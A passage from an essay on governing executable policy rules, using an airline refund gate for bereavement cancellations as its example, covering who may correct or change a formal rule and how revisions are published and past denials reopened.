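To correct for this, the airline should ask whom the old rule protected before it approves a new one. Here it could require the consent of every traveller, or let the passenger cancel only her own seat. It should also let people complain about actions the gate allowed, and search for actions the gate wrongly allowed. Ye and colleagues include a similar step, in which a language model takes a specification that has passed its tests and tries to construct cases that the specification wrongly accepts or rejects.

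Finally, some changes cannot keep the guarantee the gate exists to provide. If a dispatch plan would overload a power line, no rule can both admit the plan and guarantee that the line stays within its limit. Andrew and colleagues' algorithm can similarly establish that no extension of a time limit would work. The grid operator should tell the affected households plainly that no rule can admit the plan and keep the guarantee. It can then check whether its model of the line was too cautious, look for a smaller plan that would keep their power on, or pay them compensation.

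### Who may change the rule

Engineers should be free to correct a formal rule that mistranslates the written policy. Palumbo and colleagues describe two checks that help identify such errors. A coverage check tests whether at least one formal rule represents each written requirement, and a faithfulness check tests whether the written policy justifies each formal rule. If the airline's policy listed bereavement as a covered reason and the formal rule omitted it, the coverage check should find the gap, and an engineer could add the clause.

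The actual policy is a harder case because it promises a refund for "health or weather reasons". An engineer who added bereavement to those reasons would be changing the policy while calling it a bug fix. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a check may fail because the source text is ambiguous. Somebody then has to decide what the text means before the engineer can translate it.

In most cases, a simple test would show whether an engineer can correct a formal rule or the policy's owner must decide. Before editing the rule, the engineer must quote the sentence in the written policy that the rule gets wrong. If the engineer can do so and a second reader agrees, the engineer can correct the rule and inform the owner. If the engineer can't find such a sentence, or if it has two reasonable meanings, the decision goes to the owner.

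Even careful translation involves decisions that look technical. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, work on French housing benefits in Catala uncovered interpretive "micro-choices" through legal analysis and interviews, rather than by comparing the program's outputs with another program's. The airline's 24-hour window involves such a choice if the policy doesn't say whether the clock starts when the passenger pays or when she receives her confirmation.

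The rule's owner is whoever had the authority to make it. For the cancellation policy, that may be a manager at the airline, but if a separate insurer pays the refunds, the insurer must also agree. For a welfare benefit, it is usually a legislature. A government's programmers can't add a hardship exception to a statute, however many appeals succeed, although they must carry out a court judgment that requires one.

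This division protects people from engineers who would quietly rewrite policy, but it also lets an owner do nothing. The owner should have a deadline, publish reasons for rejecting a change, and tell the appellant which regulator or court can consider the matter next. In the meantime, staff can keep approving bereavement cases one at a time. If this continues for months, the airline in effect has two policies, and passengers who don't appeal are treated worse than those who do.

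### Publishing the change and reopening refusals

The new version needs a number, a starting date and a plain-language explanation, next to the formal clause and the sentence it implements. The airline should also state what the change newly permits and which earlier guarantees it withdraws. Passengers who have already booked will want to know which version applies to them. Because the bereavement clause only adds a right, the airline could apply it to every existing booking without making anyone worse off under the cancellation rule.

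It can then search its denial records for every case x in which

Old(x) = deny and New(x) = allow.

Rerunning both rules finds these cases quickly if the records contain the right facts. If the recorded reason is "death in the family", the decision will change to an approval, although someone may still need to ask for a document. If the recorded reason is only "not health or weather", the decision will not change, because the old gate did not need to store anything more specific. The airline would have to write to those passengers and ask why they cancelled.

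The search will also miss passengers whom the agent turned away without submitting a request to the gate. The airline could look for them in its stored conversations, or announce the change and invite claims. Many of their flights will have left long ago, so a corrected verdict will help those passengers only if it comes with the refund.
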